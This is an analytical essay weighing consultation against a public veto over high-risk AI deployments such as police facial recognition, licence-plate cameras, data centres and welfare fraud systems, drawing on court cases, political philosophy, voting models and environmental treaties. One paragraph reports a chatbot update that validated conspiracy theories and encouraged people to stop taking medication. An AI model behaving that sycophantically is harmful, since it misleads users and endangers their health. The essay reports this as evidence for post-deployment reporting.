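# Veto or consultation: how much power the affected public should have over high-risk AI deployments

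## What consultation, consent and veto mean, and how to tell whether they worked

Public participation in AI deployment covers the rules and practices by which the affected public can learn about a risky AI system before it goes into use, comment on it, or stop it. The affected public are the people who bear the risks or burdens of a deployment, whether or not they use the system. A high-risk AI deployment means putting into use an AI system, or a facility that runs AI, that could seriously harm people's rights, safety, livelihood or surroundings. Police software that picks faces out of a crowd is one example, and a data centre beside a village may be another. The deployer is the company or public body that wants to go ahead with the deployment.

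Consultation is a duty to hear the affected public before deciding, and it leaves the decision with the decision-maker. A veto lets the affected public stop the deployment, and the deployer or decision-maker cannot override it alone. Neither consultation nor a veto is obviously right for every case, because people who are consulted may have the better argument and still lose, and people with a veto may block something that would have benefited a much larger number.

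### Six arrangements for one set of cameras

The Metropolitan Police in London use live facial recognition. Cameras scan faces in public places, and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If there is no match, the software deletes the biometric data immediately. Mistakes can affect passers-by. The High Court recorded in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) that in February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

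Suppose the police want fixed cameras of this kind in Croydon, south London, as they did in 2025. Residents' options depend on the arrangement in force.

| Arrangement | What residents can do | What the police must do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Find out about the cameras and avoid them | Publish the policy and say where the cameras run | The police |
| Comment | Send in objections | Receive them before deciding | The police |
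| Comment with reasons | Send in objections and read an answer | Explain what they accepted and rejected | The police |
| Suspensive consultation | The same, with the cameras off in the meantime | Finish the consultation before switching on | The police |
| Consent with an override | Refuse | Win agreement, or persuade another body to set the refusal aside | The other body |
| Consent without an override | Refuse | Win agreement or give up | The residents |

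"Consent" is a less precise term than "veto". Some rules require a deployer to seek consent without specifying that a refusal blocks the deployment, which amounts to consultation.

Londoners have notice that the police use live facial recognition. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, argued in court that the police policy of September 2024 left officers too free to choose where and against whom to use the cameras. The court dismissed the claim in April 2026. *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*, in Twickenham Nub News, reports that one reason was that the policy lets people foresee, to a reasonable degree, what may happen if they travel through an area where the cameras are running. Someone who knows that can take another street. The judges also said they were not ruling on the merits of facial recognition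 and rejected expert reports on its reach and effectiveness, so the case could not help a resident who thinks the cameras are lawful but wrong.

Londoners have also had the chance to comment and read a response. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) invited views from the wider public between 4 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, and the ministry, which is responsible for policing in England and Wales, promised to respond within twelve weeks. Its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), came out on 4 November, nearly 38 weeks after the consultation closed. The government summarises the views it received and says that it intends to pass a new statute and set up an independent oversight body. Amnesty International's *Public participation in decision-making* (2025), a guide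 for human rights researchers, treats this kind of explanation as the minimum people can expect from an authority that does not act on their concerns. A deployer that publishes its reasons opens them to criticism, but it still makes the decision.

The Home Office consultation did not suspend the use of facial recognition in London. The fixed cameras in Croydon ran from October 2025 to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), so they started before the consultation opened and kept running until after it closed. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* asked the government to halt the rollout until it had better data protection in place. By the time the government published its response, it had put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans. Sixteen days after the response,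 Big Brother Watch (2026) was objecting to a new trial in which 100 London officers carry handheld facial recognition devices. Under suspensive consultation, the Croydon cameras would have stayed off until the Home Office had responded, and residents could have gone to court over an early start. This power would only have delayed the cameras, but a deployer with a timetable may make concessions to avoid delay.

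Small differences in an ordinance's wording can change how much power residents have, as a proposal in Atlanta shows. The city council has been debating a three-tier ordinance that. according to Llerena (2026) in *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology*, would require public comment or full council approval before the police deploy high-impact technology. Public comment before deployment is suspensive consultation, which the police can satisfy by listening, whereas full council approval is consent, given by elected members on residents' behalf.

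San Francisco moved the other way. In 2019 its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, banned face surveillance and required the police to get the Board's approval before adopting other surveillance tools, measures celebrated in the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. In 2024 voters loosened the approval requirement through a ballot measure, Proposition E. According to the City and County of San Francisco's official text (2024), the police may now use a technology for at least a year before the Board can disapprove the policy for it. EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the measure, quoted wording that lets use continue after that year unless the Board passes an ordinance against it. If the Board does nothing, the police can therefore keep using a tool that they previously could not have adopted without its approval.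 HITB, a security news site, reported that the measure passed with 60 percent of the vote and left the face recognition ban in place.

San Diego has consent with an override. *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (Bowen, 2026) reports that when a council committee voted in October 2026 to end the city's use of licence-plate cameras, the decision still needed the full council's approval, and the mayor could veto it. A power without an override would be much stronger. If Croydon's residents had such a power, their refusal would bind both the police commissioner and the home secretary. Parliament could still repeal the rule that gave them the power, much as San Francisco's voters rewrote theirs, so "without an override" can only mean that nobody may set aside a particular refusal while the rule stands.

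### Arnstein's ladder, and power on paper

Rankings like this one descend from *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and had seen a great deal of participation that changed nothing. Her ladder has eight rungs. She called the bottom two (manipulation and therapy) nonparticipation, because officials use them to educate or "cure" the people who turn up. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens can bargain or hold the majority of seats.

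Arnstein calls consultation on its own a "window-dressing ritual". One of her examples is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a grant proposal that residents had no part in drafting. The organisers told a crowd of 300 that the meeting was itself participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on each component.

Writers on AI have also taken up Arnstein's ladder. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation. The essay adds that AI systems keep changing after launch, through new data and model updates, and that by then the participation has usually ended. Consent given once covers only the system as it was at the time. Mushkani (2026), in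 *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis from Montréal that also starts from the ladder, concludes that cities should therefore have to re-commission such systems periodically.

Arnstein meant the rungs to track how far citizens determine the outcome. An ordinance shows only their formal power, however, and her own cases show that citizens can have formal power without determining the outcome. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. The plan put four in the white district and two in the black one. When black representatives objected, an official replied with a long technical account of land costs that most of those present did not follow, and the residents then formally consented to the plan.

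Influence can also exceed formal power, since a deployer who fears an election or a lawsuit may make concessions to people who have none. Arnstein acknowledged that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs, and that hers leaves out the main obstacles to participation, including racism and paternalism among officials and the difficulty poor communities have in organising a representative group. Those obstacles are a large part of why formal powers go unused.

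### What a veto can stop

A ranking of powers also says nothing about what the power applies to. The phrase "AI deployment" covers at least three different objects.

The narrowest veto covers an AI system's use in one place. Croydon's cameras affect people who walk through Croydon, and a refusal there would leave every other borough as it was. The wording of a veto matters even at this scale. Morano (2026) reports in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* that Fresno's council approved licence-plate cameras from Axon in December 2026 to replace those of a rival, Flock, over residents' objections. A veto over the Flock contract alone would have let residents reject Flock's cameras but not Axon's.

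Refusing a data centre is different from refusing the AI it runs. The neighbours live with the centre's noise, land use and demand for power and water, and they are well placed to judge those burdens. The models inside may serve people on another continent, and if the neighbours refuse, the company may build elsewhere and release the same model on the same day. Someone who fears the model may still vote against the building, since only the building is up for a vote.

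Releasing a model to everyone affects people far beyond any one town, so no town can stop it by refusing or consent on behalf of everyone else. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, it cannot take them back. British policing has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The Home Office has tested a new algorithm for searching stored images of faces, and police forces will be able to adopt it from 2027. Whoever approves that algorithm makes a decision for many forces at once, and a local vote about cameras would not change it.

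### Three traditions outside AI

Much of the experience with these powers comes from land, pollution and general policy-making. Under free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), the international legal standard for decisions affecting Indigenous peoples, the state consults a people in order to obtain its agreement. Amnesty International ranks FPIC above information and consultation, and holds that a decision that risks significant harm to a people's rights should go ahead only if they consent. Human rights bodies have applied FPIC almost exclusively to Indigenous peoples, so the residents of Croydon could not ordinarily invoke it.

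Access rights are legal rights to obtain environmental information, to participate in decisions, and to go to court to enforce the first two. They do not include a veto. The Aarhus Convention guarantees these rights mainly in Europe and Central Asia, and the Escazú Agreement guarantees them in Latin America and the Caribbean.

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Governments have begun to convene them on AI. An assembly is a careful form of consultation unless an authority has bound itself in advance to follow the recommendations.

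### The test of constraint

We can test whether any of these powers achieved something by asking whether a powerful actor did something it would otherwise not have done. This is a separate question from where the power sits on a scale. To answer it, we need to know what the deployer wanted at the outset, what it did in the end, what would have happened without the mechanism, and whether the mechanism caused any difference, rather than protest, cost or a court. The deployer was constrained if it accepted something it would not otherwise have accepted. The outcome then gets one of five grades.

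- **Stopped:** the deployment does not happen, or ends.
- **Redesigned:** it goes ahead in a form the deployer would not have chosen, with fewer cameras, say, or stricter limits on data.
- **Paid for:** it goes ahead as designed, and the deployer pays compensation or shares gains that it would otherwise have kept.
- **Delayed:** it goes ahead as designed, but late.
- **Unchanged:** the deployer does what it planned, when it planned.

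Los Angeles is a clear first case. The police wanted a free three-month trial of 30 licence-plate cameras on street lights (MyNewsLA, *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program*, 2026), and the city's Board of Police Commissioners had approved it. On 6 October 2026 the city council voted 10–4 to review the decision, citing privacy and data collection (MyNewsLA, *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts*, 2026). Three weeks later the council voted 9–6 for a veto, but a veto needed ten votes (Rainey, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, 2026), so the trial could proceed. Even a successful veto would only have sent the agreement back to the Board. The case is graded "delayed" because the Board's approval would have stood without the review, so the review probably caused the three-week delay.

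Richmond, also in California, gets the same grade for now. In *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes*, Umanzor (2026) reports that the council put off approving licence-plate cameras until city staff had compiled data on what the existing ones achieve, and that the police warned they might have no working cameras by the end of the year. If the delay outlasts the existing cameras, it will amount to a stop, at least for a while. Fresno is graded "unchanged", unless it turns out that the objections caused the switch of supplier and that the new system treats drivers differently.

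San Diego's council went furthest, voting in November 2026 to remove the city's licence-plate cameras and "smart streetlights". If the vote survives a possible veto by the mayor, the grade is "stopped". *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) reports that several members had changed their minds amid growing worry about privacy and police abuse. The council's formal power let it vote for removal, but that power does not fully explain the outcome, because a city with the same rules and a quieter public might have kept its cameras.

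London needs two grades. The Croydon trial was "unchanged", since it continued throughout the consultation. The promised statute looks more like a redesign, because the new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. But the government was consulting on a new legal framework from the start, so only what ministers added or dropped after the replies can be credited to them. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, who represents a Croydon seat, said the public supports the technology "by and large" but wants more assurance on safety and privacy.

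An earlier tightening of the police's rules for the cameras was probably due more to a court than to any consultation. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal faulted the South Wales police for having no clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could operate. London's 2024 policy has such criteria, and the High Court relied on them when it found the policy lawful.

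Evidence about what would have happened otherwise is rarely this good. The best evidence is usually a document that predates the dispute, such as a contract, site plan or budget. Comparison with a similar place that lacked the mechanism also helps. The deployer's own account may overstate or understate the public's influence. A company that wants goodwill may credit residents for a change it had already planned, while one that fears setting a precedent may blame costs for the end of a project that residents stopped. Evidence that the public constrained a deployer also doesn't show that the result was beneficial, because blocking a useful system is as much a constraint as blocking a harmful one.

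### Why refusal rates mislead

A veto isn't necessarily a formality just because residents refuse only 3 percent of proposals. An invented example shows why. Residents of two towns, Alder and Birch, have the same veto, and deployers in each town start with 100 projects they would like to carry out.

| What happened | Projects in each town | Why, in Alder | Why, in Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never proposed | 30 | Deployers expected a refusal | Investors pulled out |
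| Redesigned before any vote | 16 | Deployers hoped to head off a refusal | A national regulator insisted |
| Paid for before any vote | 8 | Deployers hoped to win residents over | National law required the payment |
| Approved unchanged, nobody sought a refusal | 40 | In 12 cases opponents expected to lose; in 28 few people objected | The same |
| Approved unchanged after a contested vote | 4 | Opponents lost | The same |
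| Refused | 2 | Opponents won | The same |

Each town's public record lists 70 proposals and 2 refusals, a refusal rate of just under 3 percent. In Alder the veto changed the outcome of 56 projects: 30 that were never proposed, 24 that deployers altered or paid for in advance, and 2 that were refused. In Birch it changed only the 2 that were refused. The rates are identical because the weakest projects drop out before anyone can refuse them and sensible deployers make concessions before the vote, so a veto that deployers fear may rarely lead to a refusal.

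Counting only the contested votes is even more misleading, but in the opposite direction, because it makes the veto look too strong. Opponents forced six votes and won two, a success rate of one in three. But in 12 other cases, people who wanted a refusal did not ask for one because they expected to lose. If they had asked and lost, the rate would have been 2 in 18, or one in nine.

Vote counts can't distinguish Alder from Birch. Withdrawn applications, early designs and lists of sites that a company considered and dropped could help, as could evidence from places where the rule itself changed, such as San Francisco. If its police have adopted tools since 2024 that they never put to the Board under the older law, some of those tools may belong in the "never proposed" row for the earlier years. Even that comparison is imperfect, because a city where 60 percent of voters chose to loosen the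 rule might also have had a Board more willing to approve the tools.

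## Deciding whether a veto is warranted

Supporters of a veto usually argue that nobody may impose a grave risk on others without their agreement, that people are not free while someone has power over them that they cannot refuse, or that those who bear a harm know it best. Critics answer that every useful activity imposes some risk, that elected governments already represent everyone, and that a small group could use a veto to block something many people need, or demand payment for not using it.

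### Imposing risk without agreement

Most people accept that it is wrong to injure someone without their agreement. By similar reasoning, it seems wrong to expose someone to a serious risk of injury without their agreement, even if the injury never happens. On this view, a passer-by whom a police camera might misidentify as a wanted man has grounds for complaint before any officer stops him. If people have a right not to be exposed to such risks without their agreement, the natural way to protect it is to let them veto the deployments that would create those risks.

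Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. If everyone at risk had to agree, any resident could stop anyone else from driving in their town, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk. People would block one another until nobody could do much at all, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

One reply limits the right to risks above some threshold, so that a one-in-a-hundred chance of wrongful arrest would need agreement and a one-in-a-billion chance would not. But the encyclopedia entry points out that a theory based purely on rights and duties cannot set this threshold by itself, and will have to rely on probabilities or the size of the benefits. Another reply lets people impose risks as long as they compensate those who bear them. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with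 both replies, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless there is an adequate account of the threshold.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has a more workable answer. He argues that everyone has a right not to have others put their health or property at risk, but that other considerations can override it. The difficulty is deciding when, and part of his solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is reciprocity. One driver may endanger another because the other may do the same in return. More generally, a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it.

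Whether a veto is warranted depends partly on reciprocity, meaning whether the people who bear a deployment's burdens also benefit when others bear them. A navigation app may send strangers' cars down a user's street, but it also sends that user down theirs. When a fraud-detection system checks only welfare claimants, they risk false accusations, while most of the savings go to taxpayers the system will never check. The claimants therefore have a much better case for a binding say than the app's users do.

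Even then, the argument does not directly justify a group veto, because each person consents individually. Giving every claimant a veto would bring back paralysis, while deciding by majority could leave almost half of them bearing a risk they voted against. A collective veto is a compromise between protecting each person and getting anything done, and its defenders need a further reason for choosing that compromise.

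### Power that nobody can refuse

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination provides a reason for a veto that does not depend on harm. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) describes someone who faces a set of open doors and a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. The person can walk through any door, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. By this standard, a police force that listens to residents and does most of what they ask still dominates them if it is free to ignore them, and better consultation would not change that.

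The objection to a veto is that the police answer to elected governments, which represent crime victims, commuters and taxpayers as well as the people who live beside the cameras. A veto would give those residents control over whether the cameras could be used.

Pettit (2019) argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a state's power is legitimate when its citizens share equally in controlling it, even if some of them do not consent. Pettit adds a "tough-luck test" in the 2024 essay. Any decision will displease some people, but under sound arrangements they can attribute their defeat to bad luck, without suspecting the decision-makers of hostility or indifference towards them. Voting alone is unlikely to achieve this, so Pettit also wants entrenched rights, checks and balances, and ways for people to challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. The Stanford Encyclopedia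 of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that domination comes in degrees, so a court that only partly restrains the police still reduces it.

The argument from power therefore supports a veto only where these other controls fail, as they sometimes do. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) describes a British government using a compliant majority in the House of Commons to force through a bill without having to answer its critics. Residents of a district that gets a waste plant, then a prison, then a data centre cannot attribute all three to chance. Migrants usually cannot vote in the country whose border agency screens them with AI.

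Not every deployer answers directly to an elected government. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), an article from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, points out that a handful of companies, and a smaller number of people within them, control the most advanced AI systems. Where no public body has to approve a deployment, elected governments represent everyone only in the sense that they could have passed a law and did not.

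Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, take the argument from power furthest. They propose vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI for military use and surveillance. Surveilled communities would have seats on the bodies that hold these vetoes, with as much power as the technical experts. A body could veto a transfer or deployment only on grounds set in advance, such as a breach of international law, and the party it refused could appeal.

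Sahoo and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their proposal for a veto. In their toy model, responsibility becomes harder to enforce as it passes through more actors, and with six actors and the default settings only about 13 percent of it is enforceable. They assume, rather than derive, that a veto raises this to 100 percent. Their precedents are nuclear inspection, the boards that review medical research, and export controls, where officials or professionals, rather than the people at risk, hold the power to refuse. They acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a veto body, and they call for research on how real vetoes have worked.

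### Who knows the harm best

People affected by a system notice problems that its makers miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon found it validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that OpenAI had not spotted the problem in advance and withdrew the update about a week later, after enough people had complained online.

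This is good evidence that users have useful knowledge, but it is a poor argument for a veto before launch. The users discovered the fault by using the system, so they would have had no evidence of it if they had voted on the update the day before. Such knowledge supports a power to suspend a deployment, or reopen the decision, once the system is running.

Dai and colleagues suggest a more modest mechanism. An administrator would collect individual reports and act when certain patterns appeared, much as US health agencies do with reports of vaccine side effects. They prefer this to relying on social media, where news of a fault spreads if the fault affects everyone and makes for a funny or shocking post. A fault that hurts a small group may never be noticed there.

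People can also know what a harm is like without knowing how likely it is. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments, describes some common distortions in how people weigh risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and a cut in risk from 2 to 1 percent matters more to them than a cut from 51 to 50. Residents may therefore refuse a deployment because of a remote danger while accepting larger everyday ones. A deployer with money at stake is also unlikely to judge the danger neutrally.

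If the point is only to get the affected public's knowledge to the decision-maker, consultation should be enough, and a veto is needed only if the decision-maker has a reason to disregard what it hears. IHRB thinks companies building data centres often have such a reason. They are in a hurry and face fierce competition, so they treat engagement as something to manage, and communities report that companies consult them without really listening.

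### How many people should have to agree

If a group has some power to refuse a deployment, somebody has to decide how many of its members must agree before the deployment goes ahead. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modelled this kind of choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a self-interested person would want for a group without yet knowing what the group would have to decide. This person worries about external costs, which are the harm they suffer from other people's decisions, and decision-making costs, which are the time and effort they spend reaching agreement.

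Both costs depend on k, the share of the group that must agree. If any one member can act for the group, k is close to 0 and the person can expect many decisions that hurt them. As k rises, fewer of those decisions get through. At k = 1 (unanimity), the expected external cost is zero because the person would refuse anything harmful. Decision-making costs rise with k, and the book's chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* observes that if they were the only costs, the best rule would be dictatorship. An earlier chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, adds the two costs and picks the k that minimizes their sum.

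Buchanan and Tullock drew the curves without giving them formulas, so the ones here are invented. Let the external cost be a(1 − k)², where a is the harm that the person expects if anyone can act alone. Let the decision-making cost be ck², where c is the cost of getting everyone to agree. The person wants to minimise

a(1 − k)² + ck²

The derivative is −2a(1 − k) + 2ck, which is zero when k = a/(a + c). The table shows the results for c = 40.

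| Harm if anyone can act alone (a) | Best k | Total cost at the best k | Total cost at k = 0.5 | Total cost under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 13 | 15 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 29 | 35 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 36 | 110 | 40 |

The share of people who must agree should rise with the severity of the possible harm. When a is 20, letting anyone act alone leads to a loss of only 20, which is less than the loss under unanimity. When a is 400, unanimity is almost as good as the best rule, while requiring only half the group to agree leads to three times the loss. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority. They expected people to want near-unanimity for decisions that change rights they already hold. Their example was a zoning board that may need nearly all the neighbouring owners to agree before it allows a new use for a plot of land.

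The exact shares depend heavily on the invented curves. Buchanan and Tullock thought that decision-making costs would rise steeply near unanimity, because the last few people can hold out for more. If we replace ck² with ck²/(1 − k), which grows without limit as k approaches 1, the best k for a = 400 falls from 0.91 to about 0.65. The model supports requiring more agreement when the stakes are higher, but it can't determine whether a law should require 65 or 90 percent.

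The model also assumes that people do not know which side of future decisions they will be on, which gives them a reason to choose a rule that is fair to everyone. Residents of a street where the police want cameras already know which side they are on. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting groups, one of which already dominates. The model takes the group's membership as given too, although in real disputes people often disagree about who counts as affected.

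The rule's effect also depends on what requires unanimous consent. Requiring it for a deployment protects the neighbours, while requiring it for a ban protects the deployer. The model covers only costs to members of the group, so it leaves out a patient in another city who would have benefited from a blocked deployment.

### Bargaining with and without a veto

Suppose a deployer would gain 100 from a deployment that would cost residents 40. Under consultation, the deployer hears their objections and goes ahead, but under a veto it has to buy their agreement. The residents will accept anything over 40 and the deployer will pay anything under 100, so say they settle on 70. The deployment goes ahead in either case, for a net gain of 60, but the veto changes who gets that gain, leaving the residents 30 ahead instead of 40 behind.

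Now suppose the residents would lose 140. Under consultation, the deployer still goes ahead, and the two sides together are 40 worse off. Under a veto, the residents refuse because the deployer cannot afford a payment they would accept. The veto stops a deployment that would do more harm than good, without any official having to measure the harm.

This works only if the residents judge their loss correctly. If they would lose 40 but think they would lose 120, they refuse, and a net gain of 60 disappears. If they would lose 140 but think they would lose 40, they accept 70 and end up 70 worse off.

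The veto can also lead to the wrong decision when the deployment affects outsiders. Suppose that the residents would lose 140 and know it, but people elsewhere would gain 80. The total gain of 180 would exceed the residents' loss, but the residents refuse because the deployer has only 100 to offer. Or suppose that the residents would lose 40 and people elsewhere would lose 80. The residents accept a payment of 70, and the deployment goes ahead even though the total loss of 120 exceeds the deployer's gain of 100.

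| Case | Net result under consultation | What residents do with a veto | Net result under a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents lose 40 | +60 | Accept 70 | +60 |
| Residents lose 140 | −40 | Refuse | 0 |
| Residents lose 40 but expect to lose 120 | +60 | Refuse | 0 |
| Residents lose 140 but expect to lose 40 | −40 | Accept 70 | −40 |
| Residents lose 140, outsiders gain 80 | +40 | Refuse | 0 |
| Residents lose 40, outsiders lose 80 | −20 | Accept 70 | −20 |

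The veto produces a better net result than consultation in one of these cases and a worse one in two. But the net result doesn't show who bears the losses. When outsiders gain 80, consultation produces the larger total but leaves the residents 140 worse off, which many people would think unfair. The example also assumes that the deployer concedes nothing under consultation, though a deployer that feared a lawsuit might make concessions.

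Some of these failures have remedies. Residents who have been through a good consultation are less likely to misjudge their loss, so it makes sense to hold one before a vote. If outsiders would gain 80, the government could tax some of that gain and add it to the deployer's offer until the total passed 140. An override would also allow the deployment, but the residents would bear the loss unless they were compensated.

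Measuring losses in money can undervalue harm to poor people. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed working out the value of a life from the payment people would accept for a small risk of death. Someone who would take $400 for a 1-in-10,000 risk puts the value at $4 million. Someone poor enough to take $40 would put it at $400,000, though their life is worth no less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly criticizes measuring benefits by what people would pay, because the affluent can pay more to get their way. A veto that residents can sell may therefore attract risky deployments to poor places, where people would agree for less money.

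### Holdouts and the anticommons

So far the residents have bargained as a group. Suppose instead that they are ten households, each with its own veto and each facing a loss of 4. If nine settle for 5 each, or 45 in total, the tenth can demand up to 55 for the same loss of 4. Every household would like to be the last to settle, so it may well be that none will sign. Buchanan and Tullock compare each person's consent under unanimity to a monopoly over something everyone else needs, and expect the most stubborn people to get the most.

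Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, describes how people can underuse a resource when too many owners have the right to exclude others from it, as happened with the storefronts that stood empty in Moscow after communism. A shorter account with the same title, in *The Wealth of the Commons*, stresses that such losses are hard to spot because nobody advertises a cure they abandoned when dozens of patent owners stood in the way. IHRB sees the opposite danger in AI. It thinks the overall benefits are hiding the harm to particular places, much as the national gains from free trade hid local job losses in the 1990s. I see no general reason to expect one kind of hidden loss to be larger than the other.

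If ten households share a single veto and decide by vote whether to use it, none of them gains an advantage by being the last to agree. But six households with little to lose can then sell the agreement of four with a great deal to lose. A shared veto also does not help when many groups each have a veto over the same project. If a power line to a data centre crossed twenty districts, the last district to agree would still have that advantage.

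Not every payment is extortion, however. When the residents as a whole received 70 for a loss of 40, the first 40 compensated them and the other 30 was a share of the gain, which they might reasonably expect. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, which are enforceable commitments on matters such as environmental protection and local jobs. It warns that the agreements' success depends on a community's bargaining power. Many communities have very little, and a veto would give them more.

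### A checklist

These arguments suggest seven things to check before giving the affected public a veto. Each can mislead if taken alone, so the table pairs each with a case where it would.

| Factor | A veto is easier to justify if | A case where this misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | People could lose their health, liberty, home or livelihood | A lending model overcharges two million borrowers by £10 a year each. Nobody suffers severely, but together they lose £20 million a year. |
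| Irreversibility | Nobody could undo the harm after discovering it | Residents delay a hospital's tumour-detection system by two years. Patients whose tumours it would have caught cannot get that time back. |
| Identifiable group | It is possible to say who would bear most of the harm | Householders near a police camera are easy to list. Commuters who pass it every day are not, and the camera may scan them just as often. |
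| Prior rights | The deployment would take or weaken something people already have a right to | A landlord beside a planned data centre agrees to it and moves away. The tenants own nothing and have to live with the noise. |
| Ability to opt out | People cannot avoid the system at a reasonable cost | An employer lets job applicants decline AI screening, then never reads the applications of those who do. |
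| Conflicted decision-maker | Whoever decides would gain from the deployment | Taxi drivers get a veto over driverless taxis. They have as much reason to exaggerate the danger as the company has to play it down. |
| Cost to others of refusal | Outsiders would lose little | One town refuses a data centre and the company builds in the next. If every town does the same, nobody gets the service. |

The ability to opt out matters because it separates risks people choose from risks imposed on them. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, argues that the danger from a liquefied natural gas facility is more controversial than the danger from eating saturated fat because individuals have less choice about the facility.

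The seven factors affect different parts of the decision, so it would be a mistake to add them up into a score. If there is no identifiable group, nobody can hold the veto, however severe the harm, and it is better to give a regulator the power to refuse. A conflict of interest may only be a reason to find another decision-maker. If refusal would leave others much worse off, that may be a reason to keep the veto but add an override.

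The case for a residents' veto over the fixed cameras in Croydon is fairly weak. A wrongful stop is serious but rarely ruinous, and the police can take the cameras down again. Many of the people the cameras scan live elsewhere. The best argument for a veto is that the police both wanted the cameras and decided to use them, but an elected council could make that decision instead, after a suspensive consultation.

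A veto held by claimants' representatives would be easier to defend for the welfare system that looks for fraud. A false accusation can leave a claimant unable to pay rent, and claimants have no other agency to turn to. The agency knows who they are, and it saves money every time it stops a payment. Perhaps a tribunal could override the veto if a refusal left large-scale fraud unchecked.

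## Using consultation that courts can enforce: the Aarhus and Escazú agreements

Consultation is more useful to the affected public if a court can make the authority carry it out properly. Two treaties, the Aarhus Convention and the Escazú Agreement, require states to let courts do this for environmental decisions. Governments adopted the Aarhus Convention in Denmark in June 1998, and Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Escazú Agreement in Costa Rica in March 2018.

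Neither treaty gives the public a veto. An authority that informs people in time, considers their comments and explains its decision may still approve a project they all opposed. In a case about two nuclear reactors, Slovakia's Supreme Court held that neither the Aarhus Convention nor Slovak law entitles environmental groups to have their comments accepted (Najvyšší súd SR, 2013).

### What an authority has to do under Aarhus

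Suppose a company wants to build a nuclear power station in a country that has joined the Aarhus Convention. Under Article 6, the permit authority must tell the public about the application early and let them examine all the information relevant to the decision, free of charge. Anyone may comment. The authority must take "due account" of the outcome (Article 6(8)) and publish its decision with reasons (Article 6(9)). Article 9 lets people with a sufficient interest, including environmental groups, challenge the decision in court on substance or procedure. The court must be able to grant an effective remedy, including an injunction where appropriate, and the case must not be prohibitively expensive to bring.

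The hardest requirement to satisfy is in Article 6(4) of the Aarhus Convention, which calls for early participation "when all options are open". The Convention's Compliance Committee, which hears complaints that a state has broken the treaty, has interpreted this phrase case by case. Schneider and Andrusevych (2026) collect its main findings in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025*. The Committee found a breach in Lithuania because the public could not see that officials were still legally free to choose an underground power line. A decree's title referred to an "overhead power line", and the officials' brochures described only above-ground lines. In a French case, the Committee held that a legal power to refuse a permit is not enough if authorities hardly ever refuse comparable applications.

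An authority can respond carefully to the public's comments and still fail this test. Dutch authorities agreed in 2006 that a nuclear power station would close in 2033, and amended its licence in 2013. ClientEarth's *New findings Aarhus Convention applies to life time extensions of major projects* notes that the Committee commended the authorities for grouping and answering the public's comments. But the Committee also found, as Schneider and Andrusevych record, that the authorities had already settled an important part of the decision. By 2013 they could refuse the amendment only on grounds of nuclear safety, so not all options were open.

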